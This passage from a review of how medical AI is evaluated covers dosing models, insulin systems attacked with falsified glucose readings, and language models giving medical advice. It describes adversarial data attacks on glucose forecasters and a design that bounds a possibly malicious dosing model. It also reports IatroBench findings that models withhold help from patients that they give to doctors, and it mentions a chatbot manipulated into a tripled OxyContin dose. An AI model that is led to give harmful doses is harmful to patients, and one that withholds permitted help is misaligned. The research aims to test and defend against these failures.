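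Doctors test how fast a patient's blood clots (measured as the INR) and adjust the dose, so some dose errors never reach their full effect. The best evidence would therefore be how often patients had bleeds and strokes when their doctors used the model. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* reviewed 14 studies with 122,400 patients and found that only three reported any safety outcome. None was large enough to detect a difference in major bleeding.

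Another option is to predict the effect of a dose before giving it. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, a review of drugs whose safe and harmful doses are close together, describes a model that predicts a hospital patient's INR on day five from the previous four days. The model lists the expected INR for each possible dose, so a doctor can see whether a small dosing mistake would endanger the patient. The model was 84.0% accurate in a hospital whose data was not used for training, compared with 81.9% for medical experts.

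### Learned dosing policies for sepsis

Warfarin patients settle on a stable dose that an evaluator can compare with the predicted dose. Sepsis treatment has no such reference dose, because doctors adjust intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) every few hours, and nobody knows afterwards which doses would have been best.

The best-known attempt to learn a policy is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They trained it by reinforcement learning on the records of intensive-care patients, using whether patients survived as the feedback. Every four hours, the program chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given.

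The researchers could not try the policy on patients, so they estimated its results from what doctors had already done. A standard way to do this is importance sampling:

estimated survival = (1/n) × Σ wᵢRᵢ.

Rᵢ is 1 if patient i survived and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is the probability that the policy would have chosen all the doses the patient received, divided by the probability that doctors would have chosen them, so patients whose treatment resembled the policy's advice count for more.

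The estimate soon depends on very few patients. If the policy always recommends one combination of doses and doctors give it 80% of the time, the chance that a patient received the recommended doses at all 18 decisions over three days is 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%. Out of 10,000 patients, about 180 would count, each representing about 56 people, and the rest would have a weight of zero.

The problem is worse for dangerous doses. If the policy recommends a vasopressor dose so high that no doctor ever gave it in that situation, the records contain no outcomes for it, so the estimate can't penalize the recommendation even if it would be lethal.

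Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones. This is weak evidence too, because the sickest patients often receive extreme doses. Their doses would be far from the recommendations of almost any moderate policy, and these patients would die more often whether or not the recommendations were good.

In 2022, Paul Festor and colleagues worked with clinical experts to define four types of hazardous decision in sepsis treatment, then counted how often the AI Clinician and human doctors made each. The AI Clinician made three of the four types less often, with no clear difference in the other. The researchers then added penalties for these decisions to the training, which reduced them further without lowering the policy's estimated performance. Counting hazardous decisions doesn't require guessing what would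 have happened to the patient, but it covers only the hazards that the experts thought of.

### Tenfold and unit errors from language models

A small error in a dosing equation usually causes a small error in the dose. But a language model writes the dose as text, so one wrong character can change it by a factor of ten or more.

| Slip | Size of the error |
|---|---|
| Weight in pounds treated as kilograms | 2.2 times |
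| Teaspoons written for millilitres | 5 times |
| Decimal point in the wrong place | 10 times |
| Milligrams written for micrograms | 1,000 times |

The average error in milligrams is almost useless for measuring danger. Digoxin, a heart drug, has a usual daily dose of about 0.125 mg. A model that recommends 1.25 mg a day is wrong by only 1.125 mg, but a patient who follows the advice could die. A model that recommends 950 mg of paracetamol instead of 1,000 mg is wrong by 50 mg, with no noticeable effect. Using the ratio of the recommended dose to the right one avoids this problem. On a logarithmic scale, log₁₀(recommended/right), a tenfold overdose of any drug scores +1, a tenfold underdose scores −1, and the paracetamol error scores about −0.02.

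Even the ratio misses some overdoses. An adult who has taken eight 500 mg paracetamol tablets today has reached the usual daily limit of 4,000 mg. If she asks a chatbot whether she can take two more, "yes" is a dangerous answer, although two tablets are a normal dose. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) introduces DoseBench, a test of such decisions about over-the-counter medicines. For these questions, the evaluator has to compare the 24-hour total with the limit.

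*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) concludes that further training on medical material changes the risks in a model's answers to patients without lowering them overall. A hospital that switches to a medical model should therefore count dose errors by size again. Deliberate manipulation can also produce large errors, and a simple count of wrong answers would treat the tripled OxyContin dose from Doctronic's public chatbot the same as a rounding error.

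### A large weight, a separate count or a hard limit

One remedy is to give dangerous doses a large weight. Suppose a lethal dose counts as much as 100 minor errors, and a developer tests two versions of a dosing model on 10,000 doses each.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 300 | 199 |
| Lethal doses | 0 | 1 |
| Total harm, weight of 100 | 300 | 299 |
| Total harm, weight of 1,000 | 300 | 1,199 |
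| Hard limit of no lethal doses | Pass | Fail |

With a weight of 100, version 2 scores better because it makes 101 fewer minor errors, which outweigh its one lethal dose. Raising the weight to 1,000 reverses the ranking, but a version with one lethal dose and 1,001 fewer minor errors would still score better. Whatever the weight, some number of minor errors will outweigh a lethal dose.

That isn't always a mistake, since minor errors sometimes put people in hospital. But if each minor error means only an extra finger-prick, a weight of 100 for a lethal error is far too low, and the evaluator should ask the people who set it to reconsider. Developers can reduce minor errors by the thousand, while lethal ones are so rare that a test may contain none, so a developer who wants a better score will work on the minor errors.

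Counting severe errors separately lets readers of the table see the lethal dose in version 2, whatever weight they prefer. But the count doesn't settle which version to use, and it can mislead when the numbers are this small. One lethal dose against none in 10,000 could easily be chance, and a second test might reverse the result.

A hard limit does settle it. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) combines limits with averages. A manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that more than 87% of a sensor's readings are within 20% of the true value. In addition, no reading below 70 mg/dL may occur when the true glucose is above 180, and no reading above 180 when it is below 70. One such reading in the study fails the sensor, however accurate the others are. The rule is equally strict in both directions, like Clarke's zone E. (A true 70 read as exactly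 180 would just escape it.)

### The argument over hard limits

Hard limits suit doses because an overdose is often easy to recognize in advance. A pharmacist can tell that 1.25 mg of digoxin a day is wrong without deciding how many finger-pricks are as bad as a death. A limit also stops a developer from offsetting a lethal error with better performance on easy patients, and it suits people who refuse to weigh small harms against a death.

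A sensor can meet a limit of zero forbidden errors in a test and still make them in use. If it makes none in 10,000 independent readings, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or about one forbidden error every 12 days at one reading every five minutes. A small test is also easier to pass. A sensor that makes one forbidden error per 5,000 readings has an 82% chance of passing a test of 1,000 readings and only a 2% chance of passing a test of 20,000. A regulator who sets a hard limit therefore also needs to set the number of readings, and to require enough of them at very low and very high glucose.

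The more serious objection is that underdosing can also kill. A model that never recommends insulin would meet every limit on overdoses, and a person with type 1 diabetes who followed it would die. Too little warfarin can lead to a stroke, and the patients Devereaux and colleagues interviewed feared a stroke more than a bleed. In the Chinese study, the model already recommended too little warfarin for patients who needed high doses, and a cap on the dose could only make that worse.

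Suppose a hospital's software recommends 100,000 doses a year, including ten tenfold overdoses that would kill two patients. A cap that blocks every unusually high dose prevents both deaths, but it also blocks 1,000 correct doses, such as those for patients with severe insulin resistance or on long-term opioid treatment. If the delay kills three of these patients, the cap causes more deaths than it prevents. If a pharmacist instead reviews each high dose, releases the correct ones promptly and catches only half of the overdoses, one patient dies. A hospital can replace these invented numbers with its own by logging which doses its cap blocks and what happens to those patients.

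A hard limit makes sense where almost no patient could need the dose, as with a thousandfold unit error, and a mandatory human check makes sense where a few patients might. Below that level, evaluators can weight errors by harm, as long as they report the number of severe overdoses and severe underdoses separately. None of these checks on dose size would catch an ordinary-looking insulin dose that a pump calculated correctly from a falsified glucose reading.

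## Testing insulin dosing against falsified glucose readings

An automated insulin system can calculate a dose correctly and still harm the patient if the glucose reading is false. Researchers have tested the forecast, the detector for false readings, and the program that sets the dose, but mostly one at a time.

### From a false reading to a dose

A glucose sensor sends a reading to an app about every five minutes. In many designs, a model then forecasts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and the app uses the forecast to calculate an insulin dose. The patient approves the dose, or the pump delivers it automatically. Someone who could alter the data between the sensor and the model could cause a wrong dose without tampering with the model or the pump.

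The woman in the earlier example aims for a glucose of 120 mg/dL, and one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50. When a reading is above 120, she takes (reading − 120)/50 units, so her glucose ends at about

120 − (reading − true value).

When a patient's insulin dose is calculated to bring her glucose down to 120 mg/dL, a reading that is 20 too high leaves her at 100, which is safe. A reading that is 100 too high leaves her at 20, which could kill her, whether her true glucose was 100 or 300. If the reading is too low, she takes too little insulin and her glucose stays high. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) note in *GlucOS* that too much insulin can kill within hours, while too little takes days to do so.

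Insulin takes up to six hours to absorb fully and can't be removed once given. A well-designed pump tracks the insulin still active in the body so that it doesn't repeat the whole dose at every reading. But if the reading stays falsely high as the insulin is used up, the pump will give more. A long run of false readings can therefore do much more harm than a single one.

In *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, Niu and Lam (2025) reviewed 76 papers on attacks and defences. They found that commercial products mostly rely on fixed limits, such as a maximum dose or a rule that stops insulin when glucose falls too low. The stopping rule protects a patient only if the glucose reading is accurate. Of the 16 attacks in their summary table, 14 come from research papers. The other two come from a manufacturer's notices about what an attacker could do, and neither entry describes an injured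 patient.

### What false readings do to a forecast

A group at the University of British Columbia has published three studies of this problem. In the first, *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) examined 20 FDA-cleared medical devices that use machine learning. They judged that a wrong output from eight of the devices, including two for diabetes, could be fatal. Patients often connect such software to sensors and phones from other companies, and the researchers found that manufacturers rarely assessed the security of the combination.

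They then attacked a model that forecasts glucose. The model in the commercial app they had in mind is secret, so they used a published neural network and eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The simulated attacker could change only the sensor readings and knew nothing about the network's structure. False readings had to be between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient, or between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal. The attack succeeded if the model forecast high glucose for a patient whose true glucose was normal or low.

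| True glucose | Situation | Success, least affected person | Success, most affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

The attack worked better on fasting patients because a glucose reading of 125 mg/dL counts as high for them, so a smaller change to the reading was enough. The researchers suggest that some people were harder to attack because their richer histories produced a better model.

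These results show how much the forecast depends on the sensor, but they are weak evidence that the model is fragile. Every false reading was in the high range, and a good model should respond to such readings, as it should to the falsified creatinine result discussed earlier. The remedy is to protect or check the readings.

The success rate is also a poor measure of harm, because the researchers did not calculate doses. Suppose the woman's true glucose is 100 mg/dL and she is fasting. A forecast of 130 leads to 0.2 units of insulin, which would lower her glucose to 90. A forecast of 300 leads to 3.6 units, enough to lower it by 180. Each forecast counts as one success. The model's typical error without an attack was about 18 mg/dL, so some forecasts would probably have crossed the 125 line anyway.

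### Weighting the change by its direction

The group's next study did try to score harm. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) compared the forecasts for 12 people with and without an attack, and scored each difference as

risk = weight × (forecast under attack − forecast without attack)².

| Forecast without attack | Forecast under attack | Weight |
|---|---|---|
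| Low | High | 64 |
| Normal | High | 32 |
| Low | Normal | 16 |
| High | Low | 8 |
| High | Normal | 4 |
| Normal | Low | 2 |

The order of the weights makes sense, because the three largest go to falsely high forecasts. Their sizes are guesses, since the researchers had no access to specialists and chose a series that doubles at each step. They list this choice as a threat to the validity of their results. Squaring the difference also reduces the effect of the weights, because a 42% larger change in the forecast counts for more than a doubling of the weight.

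The table has no weight for an error that leaves the forecast in the same range. If an attack raises the woman's forecast from 200 to 400, both values are in the high range, but her dose rises from 1.6 units to 5.6. The extra four units could kill her. A score based on the dose would count this error and would not need boundaries between ranges.

The researchers used the scores to decide whose data should train anomaly detectors, programs that learn what ordinary readings look like and flag unusual ones before they reach the forecasting model. They grouped the 12 people by how their scores changed over time and trained the detectors only on data from the three least vulnerable to the attack. Those three generally had glucose in the normal range more often than the others. A detector trained on someone whose glucose is often high may accept a falsely high reading as normal.

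Training on a group of three people instead of everyone raised recall (the share of false readings flagged) by 27.5% and 16.8% for two of the three detectors tested. The third already flagged every false reading. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, fell by 5% for one detector and rose by 7.5% for another. Because the training group was so small, the benefit could depend on who was in it.

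### ROAST and its harm score

Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) extended the method in *ROAST* to two large sets of hospital records. They also added falsified readings from the less vulnerable patients to the training data, so that the detectors would not learn too narrow a definition of normal.

| Model's task | Patients | Falsified reading | Less vulnerable patients | Largest gain in recall |
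|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast glucose in type 1 diabetes | 12 | Glucose | 3 | 27.8% |
| Predict death in intensive care | 13,000 | Pacemaker rate | 889 | 89.8% |
| Predict sepsis in intensive care | 40,336 | Heart rate | 11,299 | 3.13% |

They define a successful attack as one that moves a patient from a safe state to an unsafe one. In the glucose test, success again meant that the model classified a normal reading as high, so no simulated patient became unsafe. The attack almost always worked on two of the 12 people, both when fasting and after meals, and worked much less often on two others. An average over all 12 would not measure the danger to any of these four.

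ROAST drops the directional weights of the 2025 study. Its score for each moment is

impact = |β| × (false reading − true reading)²,

where β comes from a simple regression that relates the reading to the outcome the model predicts. For glucose, |β| is 10.78. The researchers say that the score is not clinically calibrated, and that valid severity weights would need medical experts. The table applies it to three false readings for the woman in the example.

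| True glucose | False reading | ROAST score | Dose | Where her glucose would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 107,800 | 1.6 units | 20 |
| 300 | 400 | 107,800 | 5.6 units | 20 |
| 200 | 100 | 107,800 | None | 200 |

The first two readings could kill her, while the third only leaves her glucose where it was. All three get the same score because squaring removes the direction of the change and the absolute value removes the sign of β. This did not distort the glucose experiment, because the attacker only raised readings, but the score would be misleading if an attacker could also lower them.

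The regression coefficient, β, doesn't affect the comparison between patients either. The researchers falsified only one kind of reading in each dataset, so β multiplies every patient's score by the same number and leaves the grouping unchanged. In practice, ROAST sorted patients by the squared change in the reading alone. That may be good enough for choosing training data, which is all the researchers claim for it, but the score is unsuitable for comparing how much harm two attacks would do.

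### How well the detectors worked

On average, ROAST raised recall by 16.2% against black-box attacks and by 3.93% against white-box attacks. These are relative gains, so 16.2% would raise a recall of 0.60 to about 0.70. The black-box figure is an average over nine combinations of detector and dataset, and the 89.8% gain for one detector on the intensive-care deaths dataset accounts for about 10 of the 16.2 points. The other eight combinations gained about 7% on average. The white-box figure comes from single-step FGSM attacks. Against multi-step PGD attacks, ROAST had a recall of 0.62, slightly worse than the 0.65 for detectors trained on all patients and falsified readings.

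Elnawawy and colleagues found that leaving the more vulnerable patients out of training improved the detection of false readings for those patients. Across four attacks and five detectors, average recall for these patients rose from 0.65 to 0.71, about the same as for everyone else. The detectors still missed almost three in ten false readings.

The simulated attacker also didn't know that a detector existed, so it didn't try to avoid one. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who did try might lower the detector's recall. The published figures are therefore closer to a best case than a worst case.

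False alarms could be a bigger problem in daily use. For one detector, which compares each reading with the most similar training examples, precision under FGSM fell from 0.60 with ordinary training to 0.39 with ROAST. The researchers had also set the detectors' thresholds for data in which half of the readings were false, but real attacks, if they happen at all, will be far rarer. If an attacker falsified one person's readings for one hour in a year, that would be 12 readings out of about 105,000. A detector that catches 71% of the false readings and wrongly flags only 1% of the genuine ones would raise about nine correct alarms and 1,050 false ones that year, so most people would have stopped paying attention to the alarms long before the attack.

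### Controllers that learn to dose by trial and error

Some experimental systems use reinforcement learning to find doses that keep simulated patients' glucose in range, instead of using a separate forecast and dosing rule. Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2024) tested one such controller, RL4BG, in *Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*. They simulated a worst-case sensor failure and small, prolonged errors, either of which could come from a fault or an attacker.

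According to Niu and Lam's summary of the results, more than 40% of the simulations ended in dangerously low glucose within a few hours when the sensor falsely showed 400 mg/dL. They also note that changes of only 1 mg/dL up or down could do disproportionate harm over time.

The result for 400 mg/dL is alarming, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the cause, because the simple dosing rule above would give 5.6 units at that reading. A fair test would run both controllers on the same false readings. The result for 1 mg/dL is more informative about the learned controller. Under the simple rule, an error of that size changes the dose by 0.02 units, and ordinary sensor errors are often much larger. A controller that reacts strongly to such a small change has probably learned something that has little to do with the patient's need for insulin.

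Chang, Krish and Rahmati conclude in their 2026 update, *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, that developers should train these controllers to withstand attacks. Another approach is to check each dose before the pump delivers it. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes a controller that forecasts the range of likely glucose levels and tests each dose against safety limits. This check can catch a bad decision by the controller, but it may approve an overdose if the forecast also starts from a false reading.

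### GlucOS: limiting what a model can dose

GlucOS is an insulin system designed for the possibility that the dosing model is malicious. Patients can install any dosing model, and a second, much simpler model limits what it can do. Venugopalan and colleagues based the limit on the idea that all correct dosing programs deliver the same amount of insulin over a long enough period, because the total depends on what the patient eats. A more sophisticated model can only improve the timing, for example by starting insulin before a meal has raised the patient's glucose.

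Every five minutes, GlucOS does the following:

1. The untrusted model and the simple model each propose a rate of insulin delivery.
2. GlucOS adds up how far the untrusted model has departed from the simple one over the past three hours.
3. If the difference is within the limit, the pump follows the untrusted model. Otherwise, GlucOS reduces or raises the dose to fit the limit.

The limit is three hours' worth of background insulin, the steady supply a person needs even without food. If the woman needs 0.8 units an hour, the untrusted model can give her at most 2.4 extra units. Those units could lower her glucose by 120 mg/dL if nothing offset them, but her body keeps releasing glucose, which uses up the extra insulin over the next three hours. The researchers accept that her glucose might still fall too low during that time.

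The test of the limit used 21 virtual patients in a simulator and a malicious model that gave ten times the correct dose. Time in range is the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

| Dosing program | Average time in range |
|---|---|
| Simple model alone | 82.48% |
| Predictive model, no limit | 88.44% |
| Predictive model with the limit | 86.84% |
| Tenfold overdose, no limit | 0% |
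| Tenfold overdose with the limit | 78.22% |

Without the limit, the virtual patients spent all their time with low glucose, and the researchers say that real people would probably have died. With it, the patients did almost as well as on the simple model alone. With an honest model, the limit reduced time in range by only 1.6 percentage points. But time in range counts high and low glucose equally, so the 78.22% doesn't show how much of the remaining time was dangerously low.

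GlucOS also compares the patient's glucose with its own predictions. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than predicted, the pump stops, and if this continues for more than two hours, the patient takes over. In 90 days of use by one person, the check was triggered 9.0% of the time, but never for longer than 65 minutes. The researchers reviewed one week with him and found that exercise had caused all five of the longer episodes.

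### What the proofs and the seven users show

Venugopalan and colleagues kept the critical code short so that they could prove properties of it. Their main dosing function has 25 lines, compared with 1,192 in a widely used open-source system. They rewrote the code in Dafny, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and proved that the key functions meet their specifications. In the process they found nine bugs, all outside the core algorithms, in places such as the user settings. They copied the corrections back into the original code by hand and tested that the two versions matched.

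The GlucOS proofs about the patient's real glucose assume that the sensor's error stays within the manufacturer's stated bounds, and its threat model excludes tampered sensors. Both models in GlucOS rely on the same readings, so if a reading is 100 too high, the simple model will also recommend too much insulin. GlucOS protects against a bad model, but it has not been shown to protect against the false readings in the British Columbia studies.

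None of the seven people with type 1 diabetes who used GlucOS faced an attack, and only one used it to control his pump. In the week the researchers report, his time in range was 97.2% with the predictive model, compared with 96.3% before, and he had no low glucose. The other six were students who used only its alerts, which warn of low glucose up to 15 minutes ahead. Over two months, their average time with low glucose fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. The drop is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and people in a study may pay more attention to their glucose.

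### What a better trial would measure

Better glucose forecasts alone don't make insulin dosing safe. *MetaboNet-Bench* (2026), a public benchmark for these forecasts, states that it is not designed to evaluate safety or robustness in real use. *From Prediction to Practice* (2026) comes closer to evaluating safety by measuring how much warning a forecast gives and how it changes when only the insulin dose changes. A model that barely responds to extra insulin could not warn a patient about an overdose, even if its average error were small. These tests are meant to come before a trial of the whole system.

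A trial of insulin dosing against falsified glucose readings should track how each false reading affects the dose and the patient's glucose over at least the next six hours. The main results should be the lowest glucose level, the time spent below 70 mg/dL and the number of episodes of severe hypoglycemia, with high glucose reported separately. Testing overdoses on people would be unethical, so the attacks have to run in a simulator. One widely used simulator has 100 virtual patients, including children, so researchers could report results for the worst-affected patients as well as the average.

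The trial should also measure how much insulin the pump delivers before the first alarm. Suppose the woman's true glucose is 120, but her sensor shows 220 for six hours, which is 72 false readings. The pump spreads the two-unit correction over 30 minutes and stops at the first alarm.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False readings flagged | 64 of 72 (89%) | 36 of 72 (50%) |
| First alarm | After 40 minutes | After 10 minutes |
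| Extra insulin delivered | 2 units | 0.67 units |
| Where her glucose would end | 20 | 87 |

Detector 1 has much better recall, but its first alarm comes too late to protect the patient. Detector 2 keeps her safe even though it misses half of the false readings.

Researchers should run the same attacks on an ordinary controller to separate the model's weaknesses from the effects of relying on the sensor. They should test readings that are falsely high and falsely low, and include an attacker who knows about the detector. They should also test long periods without attacks that include real meals, exercise and sensor faults. A detector that stops the pump whenever glucose rises quickly will block many attacks, but it will also withhold insulin that the patient needs after a large meal.

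## Testing language models that give medical advice

A model that looks for melanoma gives one of two answers, so a small table can list every possible error. A language model answers a medical question with a plan in ordinary words, such as two blood tests, a change of drug and advice on when to go to hospital, and no fixed set of classes covers all such plans. To score them, experts have to list the actions a doctor might take in each case and rate how much good or harm each would do. These ratings cover both errors of omission, such as failing to stop a dangerous drug, and errors of commission, such as recommending a tenfold overdose.

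### How NOHARM scores a plan

In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues introduced one of the most detailed tests of this kind, which they enlarged in 2026. They started from 4,356 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Doctors chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients.

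Eight language models then suggested good and bad actions for each case. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three doctors independently rated each one on a nine-point scale, which produced 12,747 ratings. The doctors considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost.

| Rating | Type of error | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Omission, if the plan leaves the action out | Severe | 24 |
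| 8 | Omission | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Omission | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | None, because the benefit is uncertain | None | 1/3 |
| 3 | Commission, if the plan includes the action | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Commission | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Commission | Severe | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it so. The main score, called a weighted F1, combines two fractions:

- Precision is the total weight of the appropriate actions in the plan, divided by the weight of all the listed actions in the plan.
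- Recall is the total weight of the appropriate actions in the plan, divided by the weight of all the appropriate actions for that case.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a patient needs four actions with weights of 24, 8, 1 and 1. Two plans each include three of them and add one mildly harmful action.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action left out | One with a weight of 1 | The one with a weight of 24 |
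| Precision | 33/34 = 97% | 10/11 = 91% |
| Recall | 33/34 = 97% | 10/34 = 29% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Unweighted F1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The doctors decided which errors were severe, but neither they nor any patients chose the weights 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues tried many sets of weights and picked the lowest set at which small changes barely altered the ranking of the models. That makes the ranking dependable for people whose own weights would be similar, but it isn't evidence that one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones. In the bowel scan experiment, the median patient accepted thousands of false alarms to find one more cancer, and someone with those values might want a much steeper scale. The stability check compared only neighbouring sets of weights, so it doesn't show how the models would rank on such a scale.

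### How often the advice could do severe harm

The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical articles or guidelines before answering. Their advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. These percentages are simple counts, so they don't depend on the weights. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so an evaluator who searched only for dangerous advice would have missed most of them. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

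"Do nothing" is a baseline here, like "treat none" on a decision curve. Every system did better, but the baseline is an easy one because the doctors who sent these questions would have done something for their patients even without an answer.

The percentages assume that a doctor follows the plan exactly, without correcting or adding anything, so they are not rates of injury. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The cases were mostly puzzling but not urgent, so the results may not apply to emergencies or hospital wards.

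Wu and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant details affected the advice. Specialists picked ten changes to each case, such as an extra item in the medical history, that should not have affected the recommendations. The 100 original cases and 1,000 altered ones make up the benchmark's 1,100 tasks. Every model performed worse on the altered cases, but the drop was smaller for the clinical tools than for the general models.

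Part of that fall may be due to chance. The researchers plotted each model's worst score against the number of altered versions, and a worst score can only stay the same or fall as versions are added. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some decline would appear even if the details had no effect. Running the unaltered case equally often would show how large that decline is. The specialists weren't trying to make the models fail, so the test measures natural robustness, not resistance to an attacker.

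### Doctors who had the model's help

In a randomised study, 101 American generalist doctors each wrote plans for six of the cases. They used conventional resources for two cases, had access to GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. They scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Plans by doctors who actually used AI scored higher still, but this comparison was not randomised, and those doctors may have differed in skill.

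Even with help, the doctors scored lower than the leading models did alone. Those who used the chat sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out good suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made. Adding all of its suggestions to their own plans would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's. Having a doctor review the advice therefore doesn't guarantee that the patient benefits from it.

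The scoring may favour the models, though. Language models proposed the actions on the list, so a doctor's good idea that no model had proposed might have earned no credit. Doctors also tend to write brief notes, and the strict grader penalized anything they did not write down. The study measured written plans and did not follow any patients.

### Advice withheld from patients

NOHARM's questions come from doctors. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) tested whether models give less help when a patient asks than when a doctor does. He wrote 60 scenarios and collected ten answers to each from six models. Each answer received separate scores for omission harm (0 to 4) and commission harm (0 to 3).

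Gringras, a physician, also gave each scenario an acuity weight, from 1 where caution is the right response to 4 for most emergencies. Multiplying the omission score by this weight turns a score of 2 into 8 in most emergencies and leaves it at 2 where caution is appropriate.

In one scenario, a patient has ten days' supply left of alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly. Her psychiatrist has retired, her family doctor won't prescribe the drug, and she asks how to reduce the dose safely. In all five graded answers, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a schedule but warned her about stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about a similar patient, it gave a schedule all five times. Omission scores averaged 2.0 for the answers to the patient and 0.2 for the answers to the psychiatrist.

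Whether the patient should have received a schedule is debatable. In his own model answer, Gringras treats ten days as too short for a safe full withdrawal, and no independent expert has judged whether a schedule was needed. He argues for giving one because refusal makes sense only if the patient can get supervised care instead. If she can't, she may get no advice at all when the model refuses.

Here are the average scores across all the scenarios that he graded in detail.

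| Model | Omission harm (0–4) | Commission harm (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |

GPT-5.2 scored safest of the six models on commission and second worst on omission. Its omission score includes 18 blank answers out of 125 graded, each given the maximum score of 4. Without the blanks, its omission score falls to 0.64, the lowest of the six. The test settings may have caused the blanks, because almost all of the model's blank answers in the main run had used up the test's length limit.

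Gringras compared models' answers to patients and doctors using 22 pairs of matching scenarios, leaving out GPT-5.2 because of its blank answers. Omission scores were on average 0.38 points higher for patients. In a subset of the pairs, he also checked whether answers covered individual actions. Models covered actions that safety training might discourage, such as giving a withdrawal schedule, 68.9% of the time for patients and 82.0% for doctors. The figures for other actions were almost equal, at 71.2% and 72.9%. This suggests that the models withhold information from patients on particular topics rather than giving them worse answers in general.

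The results can't show how often this happens to ordinary patients because, apart from six controls, Gringras kept only scenarios that had triggered caution in at least four models during pilot tests. The patient and doctor versions also differed in wording and clinical detail, and 14 of the 22 pairs had different model answers.

Another weakness is that Claude Opus 4.6 graded all the answers in this comparison, including its own. When Gemini 3 Flash graded answers from the same five models, the average gap between patients and doctors shrank to 0.22. Opus's gap fell from 0.65 to 0.06, while Llama 4's rose from 0.38 to 0.83. There is therefore reasonable evidence that some models give patients less than they give doctors, but only weak evidence about which models do. The data also did not support Gringras's prediction that models with more safety training would have larger gaps.

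### Wrong suggestions from clinicians

A doctor may include a wrong theory when asking for a second opinion. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects models' answers, using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model answered from the case alone, then with an expert's notes, and separately with notes like those an inexperienced clinician might write. These last notes left out the correct diagnosis and recommended some harmful next steps.

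The wrong notes reduced the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but did not fall for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting. The expert's notes raised the share by 20.4 points, but they contained the correct diagnosis, so some of this gain probably came from copying.

Clinicians also rated how much harm each wrong next step could do. Lopez and colleagues ran every case 20 times and counted how many of these steps the models repeated.

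| Potential harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 answers | Repeated in more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

On average, the models repeated dangerous suggestions less often than mild ones, but they repeated about a third of the potentially fatal ones at least once. The published percentages imply only 27 potentially fatal steps, so the last row is less certain than the others.

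Lopez and colleagues suggest running each case many times and keeping only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers. By their calculation, this cuts the repetition of potentially fatal steps by 83.5%, from 32.1% to 5.3%. It also removes 20.5% of the expert's helpful steps.

The benefit is probably smaller than that, because the 32.1% pools 20 answers and a doctor normally sees only one. Each step in the right-hand column appeared in 11 to 20 of the answers, and the other repeated steps each appeared in 1 to 10. A single answer would therefore have repeated between about 4% and 19% of the potentially fatal steps on average, so 5.3% might be a large improvement or none at all.

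A simpler remedy is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. In tests on three models, this and similar prompts recovered most of the lost diagnoses and greatly reduced how often the models repeated suggestions that could cause mild or moderate harm. The prompts did not reliably help with potentially fatal suggestions. GPT-5 repeated 41% of these at least once without the prompts, and between 37% and 52% with them.

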